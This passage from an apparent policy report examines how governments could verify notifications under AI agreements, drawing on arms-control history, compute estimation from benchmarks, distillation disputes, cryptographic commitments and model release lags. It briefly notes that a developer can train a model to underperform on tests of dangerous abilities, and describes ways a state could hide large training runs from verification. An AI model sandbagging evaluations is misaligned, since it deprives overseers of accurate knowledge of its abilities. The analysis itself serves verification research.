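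The American government had undermined its own announcement by using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons. The FBI and the US Army ran the operation, and after November 1969 some of the messages claimed that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the messages had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat. Still, any notification system faces the risk that a government will send a true notification while one of its agencies secretly tells the other side the opposite.

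### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on a Damascus suburb killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and all of them had left the country by June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, set up a team that year to check whether the declaration was complete.

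The team soon doubted the declaration. Laboratories found traces of nerve agent ingredients in samples taken at an undeclared military research site in December 2014 and January 2015, a little over a year after the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators compared the sarin's impurities with samples of the stockpile Syria had surrendered and concluded that its main ingredient had most likely come from that stockpile. Syria amended its declaration at least 17 times, often only after inspectors had confronted it with evidence. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues with the declaration, and 19 were unresolved.

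The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France, but these strikes responded to the use of chemical weapons rather than to the false declaration. The other parties to the treaty suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, seven and a half years after the declaration.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites in 2025. The OPCW said then that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 the old government had declared. Samples had shown early on that the declaration was incomplete, but inspectors could not search freely for the rest until the government changed. Similarly, Moscow publicly admitted the Soviet biological programme only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

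### The lags compared

The table measures each lag from the declaration or the date the duty began, except for Iraq's first nuclear programme, where the start of the programme is a better guide.

| Case | Lag | What exposed or confirmed it | Consequence for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years 7 months to Pasechnik's account; nearly 17 years to admission | A defector; autopsy samples; a new government | Private protests and a few site visits |
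| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | About 10 years | Defeat in a war over something else | Dismantling under UN supervision |
| Iraq's declarations after 1991 | 4 years 4 months to the main admissions | Inspectors' evidence; fear of what a defector would say; documents | Longer sanctions; nobody believed later denials |
| North Korea's plutonium | A few months, though the amount stayed in dispute | Samples from the processing plant | A crisis, then a deal that included aid |
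| South Africa's bombs | 17 months to disclosure, about 6 more to confirmation | The government itself; plant records | Almost none |
| Syria's chemical weapons | A little over a year to the first contradictory samples; no full inventory after 11 years | Samples; later a new government | Loss of voting rights after seven and a half years |

Inspectors who could take samples had evidence of a false declaration within months or a little over a year. Without sampling, exposure took a decade or more and depended on a defector or a war. Quick exposure didn't reliably bring a heavy penalty. North Korea's declaration was exposed fastest, yet other governments found it hard to punish a country that could respond by leaving the treaty and building more bombs. Iraq faced the heaviest penalty because sanctions were already in place and the Security Council only had to maintain them.

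### The record of nuclear inspections

Cases chosen because they are famous are weak evidence of how often inspections work. Baker's review covers three families of nuclear agreements: those that stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system in each family has no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems missed large violations.

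The IAEA's standard inspection agreements, in use since the early 1970s, concentrate on facilities that a state has declared. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these inspections. But inspectors failed to notice secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built elsewhere, and they also missed Yugoslav weapons research and South Korean purchases. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret facilities and report them.

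After the discoveries in Iraq, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples almost anywhere. Dozens of states adopted it from the late 1990s onward. Under the protocol, inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, though it is unclear how long after the event they found them. No other state is known to have pursued a nuclear weapon while the protocol applied to it, and Baker calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work.

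The other strong systems have also had few tests. Under the three American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections, there has been one allegation of a serious secret violation. Twenty-six years after one of these treaties came into force, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The international sensor network for detecting nuclear explosions picked up all six North Korean tests, but those explosions were easy to detect and North Korea announced them itself.

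Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements would be about as hard as those that nuclear agreements overcame. The preparation includes secure ways to inspect AI chips without revealing secrets, and an initial inspection system that states could strengthen later. The 2026 notification arrangements have neither. In Baker's terms, they are closer to the earliest arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which relied on satellites, although satellites are much less useful for checking AI than for counting missile silos.

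### Violations nobody found

A record of known violations leaves out any that nobody has discovered, which makes every inspection system look better than it is. Suppose inspectors catch a share d of all violations, and a share u of those they miss come out some other way, through a defector or a war. Of the violations that become known, the inspectors will have caught

d / (d + (1 − d)u).

If inspectors catch only half of all violations and one in ten of the rest is ever discovered, they will appear to have caught 91%. With three known violations, there is a 75% chance that the inspectors caught all three, so a system that misses half of all cheating would usually appear to have a perfect record. If four-fifths of the missed violations were eventually discovered, that chance would fall to 17%.

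The comparison therefore favours newer systems, whose failures have had less time to surface. Violations missed under the standard IAEA agreements have had up to fifty years to come to light, while those missed under the Additional Protocol have had at most half that. States also choose whether to adopt the protocol, and a state planning a secret programme has good reason not to. The lack of known failures is consistent with very good inspections, but also with few determined cheats having been inspected.

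Baker acknowledges that well-kept secrets would be absent from the record, and gives two reasons to think there are few of them. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which both require other people to know about the weapons. And new leaders often have a motive to reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The argument from prestige is fairly convincing for finished nuclear weapons. It works less well for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union never advertised, and for violations that fall well short of a weapon. A government could also benefit from a secret AI model for years, in espionage or research, without telling anyone it existed.

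Dyck and colleagues could estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden because one auditor's collapse brought new scrutiny to honest and dishonest companies alike. Among states, the closest equivalent is the fall of a government. The Soviet collapse led to the admission of a huge violation, while the search of Iraq after 2003 showed that its last denials had been broadly true. In Syria, the search has so far pointed to many more sites than the old government declared. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and these governments were already under suspicion. Neither the United States nor China has had its government fall since it acquired nuclear weapons, so nobody has been able to check their old declarations this way.

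### Physical traces and digital ones

Physical traces helped expose most of these violations. Human tissue contradicted the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, plutonium samples dated North Korea's reprocessing campaigns, and impurities linked the sarin in Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stockpile. Such traces are hard to remove completely. They are also hard to fake, because a state would have to know in advance which ratio or impurity a laboratory would measure.

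A training run leaves no comparable physical trace in the building, so a sample from the floor can't show which model the chips trained or when. The best evidence is in files, and whoever controls a file can delete it or change its date. If an undeclared run ended a year ago and the developer has wiped the logs, inspectors who arrive today may find only a data centre running other work.

Iraq's documents suggest that digital evidence may survive more often than this implies. In the summer of 1991, Iraq's weapons sites were ordered to save their important records, which described how to make the weapons, although Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that an order had gone out some time that year to destroy all the records. An AI developer would have the same reason to keep a hidden model. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam also told his scientists to keep their plans in their heads. Nobody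 can memorize a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so the state has to keep them on a drive somewhere or lose what it paid for. But a drive is much easier to hide than a chicken house full of paper, so inspectors would probably need someone to tell them where to look.

States could also create the missing traces deliberately. Baker gives the example of a chip that logs its activity in a way that reveals any later alteration. Such a log would serve the same purpose as the americium in North Korea's samples, but only for chips that had the mechanism before the run began.

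### Did expected exposure change what governments did?

Some documents show governments reacting to the prospect of exposure. The best come from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms policy. They record what Soviet officials told each other at the time, so they are free of hindsight. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons, because a treaty on chemical weapons was under negotiation and might bring foreign inspectors. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. The military repeatedly postponed the destruction, and Leitenberg thinks it began only in late 1989, about when Pasechnik defected. The prospect of inspections led the Soviet leadership to reduce what inspectors might find, without making its declarations more honest.

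Saddam's order of July 1991 had a similar effect. He gave up weapons because inspectors were likely to find them, then lied about having had them. Inspections led to a good deal of disarmament, but Iraq never made a reliable declaration. The evidence is weaker here because the Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with officials in American custody, who had reasons to please their interrogators or excuse themselves. But the absence of weapons in 2003 supports their account.

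Iraq's leaders at first expected exposure to be unlikely and to do them little harm. According to the same interviews, they thought sanctions would last three years at most. Pincus (2012), a Washington Post journalist, read the CIA's review as showing that Saddam misjudged both what inspectors could find and how the United States and its allies would respond. A high chance of exposure deters a government only if the government knows about it. Saddam took the inspectors' ability seriously only after they had demonstrated it, much as the drivers in Říčany slowed down only after their first ticket.

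Iraq's admissions of August 1995 are the best evidence that expected exposure can produce honesty. They came within ten days of Kamel's departure, and the inspectors' report recorded them that October. Kamel knew almost everything, and exposure was days away. Two months earlier, when exposure was only likely at some point, Iraq was still denying that it had a biological weapons programme. Even near-certain exposure doesn't always work, since the Soviet leadership faced an equally well-informed defector and kept lying. Iraq badly wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, while Gorbachev had reason to think that Western governments would protect him from a public quarrel.

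None of the five cases has a document in which a government decided against cheating because the truth might come out years later. South Africa comes closest, since it dismantled its bombs before submitting to inspections, but the Cold War and apartheid were both ending, and either could explain the decision. The absence of such a document is weak evidence against deterrence, because four of the five cases are well known because the governments cheated. A government that considered a secret programme and dropped it for fear of exposure would have had nothing to declare, and historians would have had little reason to look for records of the decision.

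## What a released model's measured abilities reveal about its past

If a developer releases a model or sells access to it, a rival can test it, even though the training run left no visible trace in the data centre. More training compute generally produces more capable models, so the rival can use the test results to make a rough estimate of the run's size and compare it with what the other state declared.

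### From test scores to training compute

The rival first runs the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that testers can mark. It collects the scores of other models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute, and uses the curve to estimate the compute that matches the new model's score. It then has to correct the estimate for the date, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less compute.

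Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the research group's version of this procedure. The group fits a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark, checks the result by leaving some scores out, and adds whatever it knows about the developer's chips. It compared the leading language models of 2024 only with models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient. Epoch AI uses test scores only when it lacks the evidence to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

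Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Among models trained with the same recipe, capability C depends on training compute F roughly as

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three families of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year.

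Suppose a reference model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a model released a year later scores 0.3 higher, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. With unchanged algorithms, the newer model would have needed e^(0.3/0.168), or about six, times as much compute. But a year of better algorithms cuts the requirement by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is also about six, so the newer model may have used no more compute than the older one. Ho and colleagues' range for that yearly gain runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, which puts the estimate for the newer model anywhere from about 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's notification threshold, to 6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

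The reference models also need to be similar in size to the model being checked. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that smaller models usefully predicted a larger model's score only when they had at least about a hundredth of its compute. This requirement is hard to meet for the largest runs, which matter most, because few models come close to them in compute and developers often don't publish the figures.

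A rival that wants to challenge a declaration needs to know the least compute that could have produced the model, rather than the typical amount. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a suitable curve to the best scores that models have reached at each level of compute. A simple S-shaped curve worked about as well as a more flexible one, even for closed commercial models on a benchmark of difficult science questions. If a state declares less compute than anyone else has needed for that score, it has either lied or found a better method, and the rival can't tell which from the score.

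### How large the errors are

Epoch AI labels each of its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true figure should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, nine times out of ten. Its estimate for the original GPT-4 is labelled "speculative" because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the chips and the length of the training run.

These factors limit how big a lie a rival could catch. Suppose it challenges a declaration only when its own estimate is higher by more than the error factor. If its errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it will wrongly challenge 5% of honest declarations, and catch the following shares of false ones:

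| Error factor | Declares a tenth of the true compute | Declares a third of the true compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 31 | 29% | 13% |

The first row looks good, but Epoch AI usually reserves that label for cases where the developer has published the details. A state that lies about a run won't supply honest details, so a rival's estimate of that run would normally fall in one of the other two rows. The rival would then miss at least half of all tenfold understatements and could not detect an understatement of 20%.

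Epoch AI's records also include only models that have been made public. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It warns that models are published some time after training, and considers it likely that the largest models of any period become public. That assumption is reasonable for companies that need customers, but less so for a government project.

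### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

The best-known test of such estimates involves DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised the industry around the start of 2025 with its V3 model and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Many people doubted its cost estimate of under $6 million because it was so low.

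Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found the training figures plausible. Each trillion tokens had taken 3.7 days, so the whole run took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. A standard estimate of training compute, six times the number of parameters in use (37 billion) times the number of tokens, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by the chip-hours implies that each chip performed roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which an H800 can sustain.

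DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone can count the parameters. The number of training tokens and the chip-hours are known only from the company's own statements. Those two figures are consistent with each other, which rules out a careless lie, but a developer that understated both in proportion would pass the same check.

Much of the dispute was about what to include in the cost. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The $6 million figure is consistent with this because it covered only the final run, not the research, failed experiments or equipment. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred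 million dollars. An agreement that required states to declare "training compute" without defining it would invite the same dispute.

In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplementary material disclosed for the first time that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. DeepSeek also said that R1 had not depended on the outputs of competitors' models. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that the company also acknowledged for the first time that it had A100 chips, which the United States had barred from export to China in October 2022. DeepSeek had used them for preparatory work with a smaller model, and may well have bought them before the ban. In June, American officials had told Reuters that DeepSeek also held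 large numbers of the more powerful H100, which Nvidia disputed, and the paper did not settle the question.

The A100s became known when the developer disclosed them, about eight months after the first version of the paper. Testing R1 could not have revealed them, because a model behaves the same whichever chips it was trained on.

### Which tests to trust

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI did not try to estimate how much compute had gone into them, either then or when it evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 2026. Both evaluations measured ability, which is the first step in inferring compute.

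On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 63%. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, so private tests are usually a better guide.

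CAISI is part of a government that has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind. It took some precautions, such as choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. A Chinese laboratory with its own private tests might still get a different result, and neither side could fully check the other's result without seeing the test questions.

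The choice of tests strongly affects any estimate of compute. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 on their scale each year, so the six months between the two assessments of V4 Pro correspond to about 0.275. With k at 0.168, that difference changes the implied compute by a factor of five.

### Better algorithms

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.9 × 10²⁵ eighteen months later. A rival that sees the ability at the later date can't conclude that the developer crossed a threshold of 10²⁶, or even came close. At faster rates of progress, the inference fails sooner:

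| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 18 months | Time until the ability needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 20 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |

Researchers have defended all of these rates. The threefold figure is an older estimate from models up to 2023, and the sixfold one is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and finds published estimates from 1.1 to 300. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. It finds a yearly gain of 16 or 60 times, depending on the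 averaging method, and its author expected about 20 times for the following year. This measure is the most relevant to a rival because it tracks how little compute a follower needs to match what a leader has already done.

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be the wrong measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The gain from a new method therefore depends on the size of the run, so a rate measured on small models may be badly wrong for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments and extrapolated far beyond them, so the pattern at 10²⁶ FLOP is uncertain.

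The largest runs have also been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More compute and better algorithms both make models more capable, and a test score measures only their combined effect.

Some of the improvement comes after the main training run, when developers tune the model with further training or give it tools and more time to think. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed measuring such gains by the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. These gains can be large. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new tuning methods let developers cut the compute for the main run about tenfold without losing performance. As a result, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI had probably used less compute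 to train it. A rival that inferred compute from ability, using GPT-4.5 as its reference, would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 took a bigger training run.

### Copying another developer's model

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make a small training run look like a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much compute to train. Most developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The American and Chinese governments are in dispute over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

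In April 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which American models each had used. The advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. It also said that DeepSeek's famous cost figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

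The agencies thought the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government directed them. In *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology*, Rozen and Vicens (2026) report that Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded by attributing the country's progress to self-reliance and asking Washington to stop making false accusations. China's commerce ministry had already rejected a similar charge about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model released in July. In its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry also described distillation as common in both countries.

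American companies' account records are probably the best evidence of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged a thousand tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek reported using for V3. Distillation on that scale could hardly replace the main training run, but it could replace much of the expensive work of teaching a model to reason and write code. The Chinese government can't inspect Anthropic's records, so it has no more reason to believe them than the US government has to believe DeepSeek's.

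If the accusation is true, Chinese models are more capable than their developers' own compute would explain, and any estimate of that compute based on their scores will be too high. The accusation also gives a state a way to hide a huge training run, because the developer could attribute the resulting ability to distillation or clever algorithms, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

A developer could also distil a secret model of its own. It could train a very large model, use the outputs to train a small one, and release the small one with an accurate statement of the small model's compute. Every test would be consistent with that statement, and the large model would stay hidden. An agreement could require states to declare the compute behind any model whose outputs they trained on, but this would still depend on their honesty.

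Provenance tests, which look for signs that one model descends from another, could show that a model declared as a new training run was really an old one with further tuning, or the reverse. When a developer tunes an existing model, the new weights usually stay much closer to the old ones than the weights of two separately trained models are to each other. Testers without access to the weights can compare the models' answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) did this for more than 600 fairly small models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They identified 80–90% of the models that descended from a given parent, and 90–95% of the models they flagged were actual descendants.

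Distillation is harder to prove because the new model has its own weights and resembles the original only in its phrasing. The public internet also contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model trained on it can end up with another model's phrasing without deliberate copying.

### What a release does prove

After these corrections, the firmest conclusion is that the developer had a model with at least the measured ability by the release date. For example, CAISI's evaluation shows that a Chinese company had a model about as capable as GPT-5 by April 2026. The real level may be higher, because a developer can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, but it can hardly be lower if the test questions were private.

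A model exists for some time before its release, often months. Testers can narrow down when it was trained by asking it about recent events. If a model knows in detail what happened in March but nothing after that, its developer was probably still collecting training data in March. This is only a rough guide, because later tuning can add newer facts.

A minimum ability is more useful for checking some notifications than others. If a state has promised to notify its rival whenever a model passes a certain test, and it releases a model that passes without having sent a notification, the rival can show that the notification is missing by running the test, without knowing anything about compute or algorithms. The state could say that it discovered the ability only after release, but that would be less believable if its developers were supposed to run the same test beforehand. To check a notification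 of training compute, the rival would have to infer FLOP from the model's score, which is much less reliable. Neither kind of check works if the developer never releases the model.

A series of releases might also reveal internal deployment, because a developer's models might start to improve faster if it began using AI to do most of its research. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change, and an acceleration could have other causes, such as a new tuning method. The signal might therefore justify asking the other government about it, but not making an accusation.

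### Sealing a declaration

A state could make its past easier to check by locking in its account of events when they happen. It may not want to publish that account immediately, because the details would help competitors. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. Like a sealed envelope, it keeps the account hidden until the state reveals it, and others can then check that the account hasn't been changed.

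The state writes a record of its training runs and adds a long random number. It puts both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the record. A year later, the state hands over the record and the random number, and its rival repeats the calculation. If anyone has altered even one digit, the strings won't match. Without the random number, the rival could discover the contents early by computing the string for every plausible declaration and seeing which one matched.

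In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a system of this kind with North Korea's nuclear weapons in mind. A state in that position might refuse to hand over a list of its sites at the start of talks, since the list could be used to target them. Under their plan, the state would commit to a complete declaration at the start but reveal it in stages as talks progressed. Inspectors would check each part as the state revealed it, and the state couldn't change the remaining parts in response to what they found.

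In August 1995, Iraq was able to change its story within days of Hussein Kamel's defection because it was not already committed to a detailed account. A state that has sealed its records has to choose any lie before it knows what a defector or a leaked document will reveal.

Sealed entries also make vague accusations easier to test. Suppose a former employee says a company trained a very large model in the spring. A rival can ask the state to open the entry for that company and those months. If the entry describes the run, the state recorded it truthfully. If it doesn't, and the employee is right, the rival has proof of a false record rather than just a dispute over whether the state failed to report a run.

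A rival could also open entries at random. If a state has sealed 100 entries and five are false, opening ten gives a 42% chance of finding at least one false entry among them, and opening thirty gives an 84% chance. The rival would still need a way to tell that the entry is false.

A commitment proves only that nobody has changed the record since a certain date. A government can still commit to a false record or leave out a training run. It could also commit to several versions and later reveal whichever is most convenient. States can prevent this by agreeing that each will publish exactly one fingerprint per month and eventually reveal the record behind every one. Cryptography alone can't solve the first two problems, because both depend on what happened in the data centre.

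### Keeping the records of a training run

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to connect the sealed record to the chips. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a detailed record of every large run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could collect a large number of them outside the system.

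An inspector could then pick some chips and read their stored fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce the record of the training that led to the fingerprinted weights. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to a hidden one. This would make it much harder to leave a run undeclared, at least on the chips that governments are tracking.

The inspector checks that a record is genuine by repeating parts of the training. Training from one intermediate copy of the weights with the declared data and settings should produce the next copy, apart from small rounding differences. If a developer has faked a tenth of the steps between copies, repeating 30 randomly chosen steps has a 96% chance of including at least one fake.

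*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added checks that take less compute. A model performs unusually well on data it has just been trained on, so an inspector can test whether an intermediate copy of the model does so on the data that the developer says was used just before that copy was saved. The developer would also commit in advance to the random number that determines the order of the data, which makes it harder to fabricate a training history afterwards.

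Repeating a model's training requires the developer's data and methods, which a company won't want to give to a foreign government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest repeating the training in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but concede that building one would be difficult.

They also describe how such records could show that there was no hidden run. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for at least 92% of them. A site with 100,000 chips would have to account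 for more than 99%. These percentages would be higher if several sites could combine their unexplained hours in one run. They would also rise as algorithms improved and a dangerous model took less compute.

Scher and Thiergart warned that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development. One of the quicker options is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and saves copies of the chip's memory. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Sealed declarations need no new hardware, so governments could begin exchanging fingerprints at any time. If developers also agreed to keep their training records, inspectors might one day check runs from before the new hardware was ready.

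## How long models and results stay unseen before release or publication

A state can test a rival's model only after the developer releases it, so the gap between training and release determines how soon a test could confirm or contradict a notification. Release dates are public, but developers seldom say when a model finished training or when their staff began using it. An empty cell in this table means that the public record gives no date.

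| Model | Trained or in internal use | Announced before release | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months from announcement to release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | | 7 April 2026, to partners only | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | | | 9 June 2026 | |
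| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned | At least 30 days to announcement |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Training data runs to June 2026 | | 1 September 2026 | At most 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 days from announcement to release |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | | | 18 November 2026 | |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and tuning it. Some people used the model before its release without knowing, because Microsoft built it into Bing in February 2023 but didn't name the model until March. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment from the safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the wait before GPT-4's release at six months and reports that OpenAI held back Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, for over a year.

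The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff spent 24 hours checking that an early version wouldn't damage internal systems, then opened it to widespread internal use on 24 February. Six weeks later Anthropic described the model publicly and gave access to selected partners that maintain important software. The company's regular safety reporting did not fill the gap. Anthropic had published a risk report in February, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's claims stop at Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

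Other dates give only part of the lag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 puts the end of the model's training data in June 2026, so the finished model was at most three months old when it came out on 1 September. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* recounts that OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it, but the model could have existed for some time before the announcement. For two of the models, only the release date is available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and the testing company Artificial Analysis gives 18 November for Gemini 4 Neon.

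OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra unusually early. On 7 August 2026, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A public statement the next day is about as prompt as notification of a crossed capability threshold could be. But OpenAI was not obliged to make the statement, which shows only when the tests took place, and Astra may have had the ability for weeks before anyone measured it.

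In the 2026 cases where the dates allow an estimate, models stayed unseen for about one to three months. That is far shorter than the 14 months at which exposure stopped deterring concealment in the earlier example, and shorter than the usual estimates of America's lead over China. However, none of these companies was trying to deceive a rival state, so the dates show how quickly outsiders could have confirmed a true notification. Exposing a false one might have taken much longer. All the developers in the table are also American, so Washington can't use it to estimate how long Chinese models stay unseen.

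### Models with no release date

The table leaves out the longest cases because a model that its developer never releases has no lag to record. Model 2 appears in it only because Anthropic chose to describe it in its August risk report. That report covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so Model 2 had existed for at least a month before outsiders heard of it. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of models it doesn't intend to release.

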